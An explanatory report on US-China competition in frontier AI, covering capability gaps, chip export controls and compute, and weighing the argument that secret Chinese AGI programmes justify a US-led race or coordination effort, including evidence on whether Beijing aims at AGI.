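# US–China competition in advanced AI and the argument from secret rival programmes to US-led coordination

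## What are the United States and China competing over, and where do they stand?

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI, and both governments regard a lead in it as a source of economic and military strength. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Tarun Chhabra (2025) divided the competition into three parts: who builds the most powerful models, whose models and chips the rest of the world adopts, and who puts AI to use fastest at home, including in the armed forces. Chhabra heads national security work at Anthropic, one of the American developers. Fears of a secret Chinese programme concern the first part.

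Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several of their developers say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work, though some definitions are much less demanding. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. (Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the phrase need not have this stronger meaning in official statements.) Training and running these models takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the calculations done on them. A developer can keep a finished model on its own servers and sell access to it, or release it as an open-weight model by publishing the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with enough chips can then run the open-weight model, alter it and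 remove its safeguards.

### The companies and their governments

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in the United States. China has many more contenders and no settled leader. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, described a "rotating cast of dozens", of which the best known are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and Z.ai. The American firms have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on advancing the frontier, as the German broadcaster DW reported, while Chinese firms, short of the best chips, have concentrated on open models that are "good enough".

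Z.ai is one example of a Chinese AI developer. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019, and it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. By July, investors valued it at about $65 billion, and its 2025 revenue was $105 million. These details come from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI.

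Neither government owns any of these developers outright, but Chinese state investors hold some minority stakes. City-government funds have invested in Z.ai, and state bodies hold 1% "golden shares" in subsidiaries of Alibaba and some other large internet companies. These shares give the state a say in management. The nearest American equivalent is the stake of about 10% that the US government took in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. American developers raise money mainly from private investors and big technology companies, whereas Chinese developers can also draw on state funds and subsidised computing. Both governments are also customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. According to Chhabra, China's doctrine of "military-civil fusion" channels commercial models into military and intelligence work.

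The two countries differ more in their legal powers over AI laboratories than in who owns the laboratories. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and a company that wanted to refuse could not appeal to an independent court. An American president can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make a company put government orders ahead of its other business, but the company can challenge the order in court. Beijing could therefore take over a private laboratory's work more easily and quietly than Washington could, though this is little evidence of whether it has done so.

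### Chips and export controls

Compute matters because developers have made models more capable largely by training them with more of it, and because every running copy of a model also occupies chips. It is also the ingredient that a foreign government can most easily withhold, since so few companies supply it. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese foundry, TSMC, makes most of the chips in American data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. US export controls exploit this concentration. Since October 2022 sellers have needed a licence to send China chips above a set level of performance, and the rules extend to many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Other controls cover chipmaking tools, and the Netherlands,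 at Washington's urging, does not let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. As a result, the leading Chinese foundry, SMIC, fits only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC, according to the research group Epoch AI. However, Epoch AI also notes that Chinese customers may generally rent computing power in data centres outside China, provided they are not under sanctions and respect limits on use. The performance threshold for chip exports remains disputed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, exported in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

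### How far behind are Chinese models?

Probably by four to nine months, though respectable people have argued for almost nothing and the number has moved about during 2026.

The best-documented measurements are American. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier. Its method, taken from school testing, treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Fitting that formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks gives each model a single ability score. CAISI then plots the scores against release dates, fits separate trend lines to the leading American and Chinese models, and measures the gap between the lines in months. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's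 GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5 should solve more than nine in ten of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months for the same model. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 matched GPT-5.5 or came within three points of it on competition mathematics, but both models got nearly everything right, so those tests cannot show which is ahead. The gap was much wider on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that are also mostly unpublished, the scores were 79% and 46%. CAISI is hardly neutral, since NIST, the standards agency that houses it, describes it as part of the effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".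 But CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, which DeepSeek did not, and its next finding was more favourable to China. In July it judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2 of December 2025, which is a lag of six months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a shrinking gap, at least on cyber tasks, where the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, in the newsletter *Import AI 465*).

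On 16 July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3. It placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before, in a text ranking by Arena, a site where users vote between pairs of answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. The first government tests, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), did not support this. Testers asked models to build working attacks on 41 real flaws in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. These preliminary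 tests covered only one kind of skill, so they cannot settle whether the overall American lead has collapsed, but they suggest that a model can do well in user votes while trailing badly on long and difficult work.

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months. This is a fair proxy for the national gap because Chinese companies make the strongest open models. The newest estimate, published in late November, is less favourable to China. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a lag of up to nine months, with export controls and a crackdown on distillation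 (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) holding back Chinese developers.

People who agree on models' scores can still disagree about how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that capability jumps with each release, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. The UK institute placed DeepSeek V4 between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The lag is about eight months counted from GPT-5 and five counted from Opus 4.5. Fitting trend lines, as CAISI does, avoids having to choose which model to count from.

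Release dates also don't show how long a company had a model before releasing it. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, noted that Anthropic already had its Mythos model in house in February 2026, whereas Moonshot probably released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. The commenter thought that accounting for this widens the apparent gap from under two months to about six.

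The figures that suggest near parity measure differences in test scores, which can be tiny on one test and enormous on another, as DeepSeek V4's results show. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported that Stanford's index put the performance gap at 2.7%. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. Still, a gap of half a year is short, and Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that the gap was "narrow and fragile" (Chan and Castillo, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026).

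### Compute and money

The gap in compute is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to trace chips, and estimates that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that would provide the same processing power. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost some $6.4 billion. Its computing capacity is 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

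The gap in new production is even wider. In 2026 Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 880,000 and Nvidia's at 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4% of Nvidia's total. Huawei is limited for now by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. H100-equivalents don't account for software or memory speed, but Epoch thinks correcting for real-world use would probably make Huawei look worse.

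China's 10% may be somewhat low. Such counts rely on what outsiders can confirm, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds. The database in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts chips by owner instead of location and leaves out smuggled ones, though Epoch doubts that smuggling could add the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of that database at about 11% when measured in gigawatts of power, which probably overstates its share of computing capacity because its chips do less work per watt. None of these methods counts the computing that Chinese firms rent abroad.

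Chinese models stay within months of the frontier on perhaps a seventh of the compute. One explanation is that national totals are a poor guide to how much compute goes into any single model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. Followers can also train competitive models with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released four months earlier. The second figure is speculative, but it is more than a hundred times the first, and the models scored 145 and 147 on Epoch's index. Chhabra attributes part of the Chinese performance to distillation. He also concedes that compute is the only major input in which China meaningfully lags. China added more than 400 gigawatts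 of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added, and it trains far more scientists and engineers.

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI, according to Stanford figures reported by Caixin Global. Comparing private investment overstates the gap between the two countries because it excludes Chinese state funds. Revenue is a clearer measure. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI.

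### The claim under examination

China or another rival state is or may be building AGI in secret, so the United States must lead an effort either to build it first or to set the pace for everyone.

Both supporters and critics of this argument often conflate three things. The first is an openly declared goal. A company or government can announce that it wants AGI, and if a state then publicly funds or directs the work, the programme is state-backed but not secret. How far Beijing has such a goal is disputed. The Wire China calls it a misconception that Beijing's emphasis on deploying AI across the economy means China is "not AGI-pilled", or not convinced that AGI is worth racing for.

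Ordinary military secrecy is different from a covert AGI programme. Armed forces in both countries classify which models they use, what they use them for and how much they spend, as they do with radar or submarines. They can keep all of this secret even when a private company built the models for office work. A covert AGI programme is a state-directed effort to build AGI whose existence or scale the government conceals. Evidence of one would have to show that people and chips are working on AGI under state direction and that the government is trying to hide this. A Chinese leader's speech about mastering AI doesn't show that, and neither does a classified contract for drone software.

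## How does the argument from rival programmes to US leadership run?

Since 2024, researchers, company leaders and a congressional commission have argued that the United States must reach the most powerful AI before China does. They agree more on this conclusion than on the reasons for it, and none of them bases the argument mainly on a secret Chinese programme.

### Who has made the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and that the free world's survival is therefore at stake. Aschenbrenner was forecasting a Chinese AGI effort and did not think Beijing had started one. He expected American spending and breakthroughs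 to prompt it, "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). He thought China could then compete by building power stations faster than the United States and by stealing the key algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. He advised planning "under the assumption that we will face a full-throated Chinese AGI effort".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that October. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking tools from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and would share AI's benefits with countries that backed it. In 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* kept this structure and added common safety rules, mutual defence and a requirement that members reject AI-powered repression.

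A month after the entente essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in defence procurement, so that suppliers filled those orders before others. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters, in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, that the Commission gave no specific investment plan. The Commission also conflates AGI with superintelligence, defining AGI as "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain but also as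 surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task.

By April 2025 Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI had spent a year studying how such a project might work and had interviewed more than 100 specialists. Their report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), says that "the race to superintelligence is already on". It offers thin evidence of Chinese state intent, citing infrastructure investment worth about a quarter of a trillion dollars in purchasing power, which "could be viewed as" a first move towards a national strategy. They worried far more about theft, and wrote that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. National security professionals told them it was a very real possibility that China would watch an American company approach superintelligence, copy what it needed, sabotage the original and give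 the copy to its own firms. Outsiders can check little of this because much of it comes from anonymous interviews and the published version has redactions.

The most recent of these documents, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), sets out two scenarios. In the first, Washington closes the gaps in its export controls and stops Chinese firms from distilling American models. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and their lead is growing. In the second, Washington leaves the gaps open, Chinese models stay within a few months of the frontier, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad. Both scenarios concern publicly known Chinese companies. Anthropic competes with those companies for customers, so the controls it recommends would also help its business. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to seek evidence from other sources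 too.

### What evidence did the Commission have?

When the Commission published its report, the commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." The journalist Garrison Lovely searched all 793 pages for the basis of that claim. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he reported finding only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the recommendations. Helberg did not reply to his request for comment.

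Lovely was right about the USCC's section on AI, which matters most here. It described a 2017 government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, a $47.5 billion round of state-backed investment in chips, and a sample of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, of which 119 appeared to concern AI directly. This evidence, all of it public, suggests that China wants a strong AI industry and a military that uses AI, but none of it is about AGI. The Commission judged that the United States led in advanced chips, total compute and models, and it cited the chairman of Alibaba, who put Chinese firms at least two years behind. This doesn't rule out that China was racing, but the Commission asked for a wartime effort without publishing evidence that China had begun one.

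Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, gave a different kind of reason in an interview for Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He was asked about DeepSeek, which had surprised Washington by publishing a model anyone could download. He said he had told his colleagues to assume that "at any time we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China is, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to tell them when China had pulled ahead. This is as close as any of these advocates comes to the argument from a secret programme, and it is a rule for acting without evidence. The rule is sensible up to a point, since governments insure against many things they can't foresee. But following it would lead to the same crash programme whatever China was doing, and it gives no basis for deciding how much to spend. Kuiken has since become the Commission's vice chair,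 according to USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026).

The government has launched one large AI project that it compares to the Manhattan Project, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025. The Commission had wanted the state to pay leading companies to build AGI as a defence priority. Under Genesis, the Department of Energy is instead joining the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data into a single platform, where researchers can train scientific models and run AI agents to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. Trump's order sets no goal of acquiring AGI, before China or otherwise, and it provided no new money. It leaves companies to compete to build the most capable general model.

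### The argument as five premises

Nobody among these advocates sets the argument out in exactly this form, but their reasons fit into it:

1. China, or another rival state, is pursuing AGI.
2. It may be doing so in secret, so a lack of visible evidence is little comfort.
3. Whoever arrives first will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
4. Chinese control of that advantage would be worse than American control.
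5. An effort led by the United States would lower the danger.

Therefore the United States should lead such an effort.

The appropriate US response depends on who in China, if anyone, is directing people, money and chips towards AGI. If Chinese companies are doing so for their own reasons, export controls and better security at American laboratories are natural responses. A Manhattan Project is a response to a state programme. If China has no such programme and its companies are not close to AGI, the United States can take its time over safety, and a crash programme no longer reduces any danger. An American crash programme could also lead China to start the state programme it was meant to counter. Aschenbrenner expected American progress to spur Beijing to act, and Beijing would find an announced crash programme hard to ignore.

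The premise about secrecy is true if a state can hide enough chips, electricity and engineers to matter. Little of the argument depends on it, and Anthropic's case would hold even if China had no secrets. But Kuiken's reason for acting ahead of the evidence does depend on it, as does much of the objection to an agreement with Beijing, since cheating is most worrying when nobody can see it. The premise also creates a problem for the advocates themselves. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness proposed offering China a deal once "it becomes clear that the US will decisively win", but a government that took hidden rivals seriously could never be sure that it had reached that point.

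The argument depends mostly on the claim that the first country to build advanced AI would gain a decisive advantage. If it would gain only an ordinary lead, the country that comes second loses money and influence but can recover. According to the USCC, China already has a clear advantage in advanced batteries, and Huawei leads the world in 5G equipment. Americans have reasons to mind these leads, but few have thought they called for a Manhattan Project.

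Kuiken put the fourth premise this way: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." The fuller argument is that tyrants have long been limited by needing other people to carry out their orders, and AI could remove that limit. Aschenbrenner described robotic police that would never mutiny and lie detectors that would find every dissenter. Anthropic pointed to the surveillance of minorities in Xinjiang as an early version of such control.

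Few people who know that record would be indifferent between the two governments. But American control is only safer if American institutions can restrain whoever holds the technology, and the advocates themselves have doubts about this. Harris and Harris wrote that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this", and Amodei worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have sole charge of AI. The argument also requires that somebody can control the system, because if nobody can control a superintelligence, the nationality of its builders hardly matters. The interviewer had asked Kuiken about humans losing control of AGI, and his comparison of the two governments doesn't answer that. If the two governments would be equally dangerous, the prospect of decisive advantage is a reason to keep the technology from any single state, including the United States.

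For a US-led effort to lower the danger, the United States has to build a comfortable lead and then give up some of it. Aschenbrenner thought that a two-year lead would let the United States delay for six months at a critical moment to work on safety, but that with a two-month lead it would almost certainly keep racing. The United States also has to protect its lead from theft. Harris and Harris wrote, "Until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose." Without this premise, the other four describe a frightening situation, but no recommendation follows from them. People who accept the premise can still reject the Commission's project. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) called American leadership in AGI vital, but they thought the Manhattan Project was too narrow a model and preferred the Apollo programme, which they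 saw as an effort by the whole society.

### Would a lead in models become military dominance?

Aschenbrenner's main example in Situational Awareness is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, with technology 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that superintelligent researchers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might create a similar gap.

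His numbers allow a rough check, because the gap in ordinary years of progress is the lead in calendar years multiplied by the speed-up. A century of progress in a decade is a speed-up of ten, so a two-year lead equals 20 ordinary years, roughly enough for the Gulf War comparison. The four to nine months by which Chinese models probably trail today would equal three to eight years, which is useful but well short of the Gulf War gap. Aschenbrenner also thought that "mere months" could be decisive if AI systems rapidly improved themselves. For three months to equal 20 years, progress would have to run 80 times faster than normal. Amodei wrote that a nation three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. That implies about five centuries of progress in three years, a speed-up of more than 150. Both men may have been speaking loosely, but their figures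 differ more than tenfold, and nobody has measured such a rate.

Before a better design becomes a weapon in service, somebody also has to test it, manufacture it in quantity and teach an army to use it. Aschenbrenner conceded that "many frictions" could slow things down, but replied that robots would build the factories too. The evidence is better for hacking, which needs no factories. According to Anthropic, access to its Mythos Preview model let the makers of the Firefox browser fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. An attacker with sole use of such a model could have exploited those bugs instead. But British testers put the best open models only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so this kind of head start runs out quickly unless the leader keeps renewing it.

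China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner believed that superintelligence would probably overcome even these, using better sensors to find submarines, mouse-sized drones to sabotage launchers, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He cited an Iranian attack in which Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" of about 300 missiles. The remaining 1% is about three missiles, which could destroy three cities if each carried a nuclear warhead. A president would have to trust an untried defence to do much better, while a rival who expected such a defence might add warheads or strike first.

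The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment that Obsolete reprinted, asked what the winner would do with a year's lead. It could hack Chinese AI programmes on a huge scale, bomb them, sell China a licence, or do nothing and enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. A lead does not stop a rival from catching up if the government that holds it is unwilling to use it. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years, and the Soviet Union built one anyway. Aschenbrenner proposed that the winner offer terms, as America did when it built the nuclear non-proliferation regime. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, when the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all had the bomb, so it is a precedent for established powers agreeing to keep others out and a poor precedent for a single winner dictating terms to its main rival.

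Advocates also disagree about this premise. Anthropic warned that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it thought a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by adopting them faster. Amodei pointed out that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, so it would be rash to rule out a decisive advantage. But so far the evidence supports only an advantage in cyber operations that lasts for months. Dominance over a nuclear-armed state would require a longer lead or much faster progress, as well as a transformed arms industry and a government willing to use its capabilities.

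### Leading allies, or slowing everyone down

The conclusion leaves open whom the United States would lead and for what purpose. Amodei's coalition would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries and stay ahead. Under proposals for pacing, the United States would use its position to persuade everyone, including China, to limit how fast AI advances. Both count as US-led coordination, and a speaker can switch between them without noticing.

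The possibility of a secret rival programme strengthens the case for a US-led alliance. Withholding chips and guarding laboratories would hamper a hidden project as well as a known one, so the allies could act without finding it. The same possibility makes slowing down riskier, because a country that paused might lose its lead to one that only pretended to. Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" for this reason. He noted that the superpowers could safely cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, and a cheat who built a few more gained little. A secret crash programme to build AGI would give a cheat a decisive advantage if a lead of a few months were enough. His argument depends on that premise. If such a short lead is not decisive, a cheat has much less to gain and a treaty is easier to keep. Fear of hidden work also gives each side a reason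 to want inspections of the other.

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic hope the United States can win first and negotiate with China afterwards. Anthropic wrote that safety talks with China have the best prospects when the United States holds a large lead. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in China's affairs if China accepted limits on the technology. Beijing would see only an effort to defeat it until the United States made that offer, and would then have to trust a country strong enough to break its promise. Amodei would leave his coalition open to China from the start, and hopes that the entire world will eventually join. However, members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so the Chinese Communist Party could join only by giving up a method it already uses to govern.

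## Does the Chinese state aim at AGI?

The argument for American leadership starts from the premise that China is pursuing AGI. Some of China's leading AI companies are, and their founders say so openly. The state's aims are less clear. It has paid for AGI research since 2020, and in March 2026 it wrote the term into its new five-year plan. But it has published no deadline or budget for building it, and most of its AI policy is about getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI that already exists. Analysts disagree about how to weigh these facts. They also disagree about whether the state's documents refer to AGI at all, because the Chinese term can mean something much more ordinary.

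### The case that it does

The fullest case that the Chinese state aims at AGI is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group that follows Chinese policy. It describes AGI as a distant research topic in 2017 and an explicit policy goal by 2025.

The early evidence that the Chinese state aims at AGI is weak. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which listed the mathematics and theory of "general artificial intelligence" among its research topics. According to the newsletter High Capacity, the term appears there once, in passing. Xi Jinping later led two study sessions on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. In 2018 he urged scientists to venture into uncharted territory, and in April 2025 he told colleagues to seize the initiative, but he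 didn't mention AGI either time. Jamestown takes the 2018 speech to assume that AGI is the goal, but this reads a lot into a call for bold basic research.

The institutions the state backs are better evidence of its aims. In 2020 Zhu Songchun founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) with backing from the city government and two national ministries. He had spent 18 years running a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that BIGAI openly aims at AGI and had recruited some 30 top scientists educated at leading American and British universities. Zhu told senior state bodies that the work was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programmes that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. He was pitching to his funders, however, and no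 official is on record endorsing the comparison.

Unlike the companies at the frontier, BIGAI also avoids very large language models. It favours "small data, big task" research, which draws on brain science and aims at systems that can do a great deal after learning from little data. Its best-known product is Tong Tong, a simulated little girl that it presented in 2024 as the world's first general intelligent agent. The Beijing government mentioned Tong Tong in its work report that year, according to the World Robot Conference's brochure *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards general artificial intelligence", 2026). The Chinese models that trail American ones by months come from companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

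Local governments followed with their own AGI policies. In May 2023 Beijing's municipal government issued measures to pool computing power, build open training datasets and explore "new paths" to AGI through robots and brain-inspired systems. Anhui province adopted a three-year action plan and co-hosted a national AGI competition with more than 300 teams. In April 2025 Shanghai announced a programme that divided AGI into subfields, including embodied intelligence (AI that learns and acts through a physical body, such as a robot's). Jamestown reads these as pilots for national policy. Chinese ministries often test policies locally first, but local officials also have good reason to apply a fashionable term to projects they already wanted.

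Jamestown dates the turning point to August 2025, when the State Council issued its "AI+" plan for putting AI into science, industry, consumption, welfare and government. The official text, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), calls for more than 70% of potential users to have adopted new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Jamestown concludes that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI" as a benchmark for modernisation. But High Capacity found no direct reference to AGI in the initiative, and China could meet both targets with the agents already on sale.

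The best single piece of evidence is the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides budgets and regulation across the whole government from 2026 to 2030. According to the official English in Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), China will "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". The phrase appears in the plan's fourth part, on building a "digital China", in a section about improving models and algorithms. It follows a list of technologies to encourage: models that handle images and sound as well as text, AI agents, embodied AI and swarms of cooperating systems. A commenter in the forum thread *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* (2026) complained that Beijing had given AGI less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

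The plan's list of frontier science projects gives that half-sentence little support. The AI entry covers chips, basic software, new model designs, algorithms for interpretability and decision-making, and data governance, but not AGI. The brain science entry does include a promise to build "a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" is a firmer verb than "explore", but it applies to a line of research that Western developers mostly neglect. The government's annual work report, which sets priorities for the coming year, did not mention AGI.

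### What CSET counted

In a 2023 study for CSET, William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and two colleagues looked beyond the intentions recorded in government plans to the papers Chinese scientists published from 2018 to 2022. They listed a dozen abilities or technologies that they thought general AI would need, including memory, common-sense reasoning, learning from few examples, embodiment, self-awareness and brain-like hardware. They searched for these in Chinese and English, and an expert screened the results. They then gave each paper two points for the expert's approval and one each for a strong journal, state funding, many citations and many downloads. If a paper reached three points, they searched for its authors' other work. They ended with 850 papers by more than 2,000 people, and concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously".

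The study establishes that many capable Chinese scientists work on problems relevant to AGI, but it can't establish much about the state's aims. The categories include perception and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which cover much of ordinary AI research anywhere. Only 61 of the 850 papers discuss AGI as such. The team made no comparable collection for the United States or Britain, so it's unclear whether 850 is a lot. They also excluded thousands of papers on routine applications such as self-driving cars, and acknowledge that the collection doesn't represent Chinese AI research in general.

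Two of the findings about institutions also need care. The study attributes 70% of the papers to five Beijing institutions, but it adds up the institutions' separate totals, so a paper with authors at two of them counts twice. The team also found that organisations already known for AGI work were especially prolific, but it had searched for papers by scientists named in its earlier research and on the websites of AI institutes, which would favour that result.

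The team acknowledges that governments don't publish their most strategic research, that other experts can't reproduce the study's choice of papers, and that imitating human thought may not be the quickest way to AGI. The last doubt has grown because large language models, which the study treated as a side issue, have since driven most of the progress at the frontier.

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou 2025) describes a two-part pilot in the inland city of Wuhan, which it presents as a rival route to AGI. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" to supply AI to the city's industries. In 2022 Peking University set up an institute there, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator". The simulator combines data on individuals, groups and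 public services into a virtual society of millions of people, on which officials can try out policies. Zhu has said it will help manage large cities, including by monitoring people's movements.

The developers theorize that an AI learns more from interacting with a city than from a fixed stock of text. Their system advises the factories and offices that use it, observes the results, and uses them to improve its advice. The developers want to extend the system across the country, and the state's main science funding body has called for proposals on this kind of simulation. Hannas and colleagues conclude that China and the United States are in a race to AGI, and that China has more than one way to win it.

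The pilot is evidence that the Chinese state wants to monitor and steer society, a goal that would make sense whether or not AGI ever arrived. The hardware was also modest. In September 2024 the project's main AI centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops, roughly that of 400 Nvidia H100 chips. The expected total for all of Wuhan's computing centres in 2025 was 30 exaflops, equivalent to about 30,000 H100s and well under half of what Huawei has at Horinger alone.

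### One term with two meanings

The Chinese term in all these documents is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The first two characters mean "general" or "general-purpose", and the other four mean "artificial intelligence". The phrase can therefore refer either to human-level AI or to general-purpose AI, a system that handles many kinds of task, as any chatbot now does.

Hannas and Chang think the ambiguity is a distraction. They told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that the AI researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term as an equivalent of "AGI", and that the two are interchangeable in the thousands of Chinese documents their team has studied. Authors often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. This is good evidence of how scientists use the term, but Party officials may use it differently, and in one well-documented case they did. In spring 2023 the Politburo called for developing 通用人工智能,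 its first use of the term. A couple of months later the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, published an article explaining it. According to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, the article contrasted it with specialised AI and described systems that can do several tasks, but did not mention surpassing human beings.

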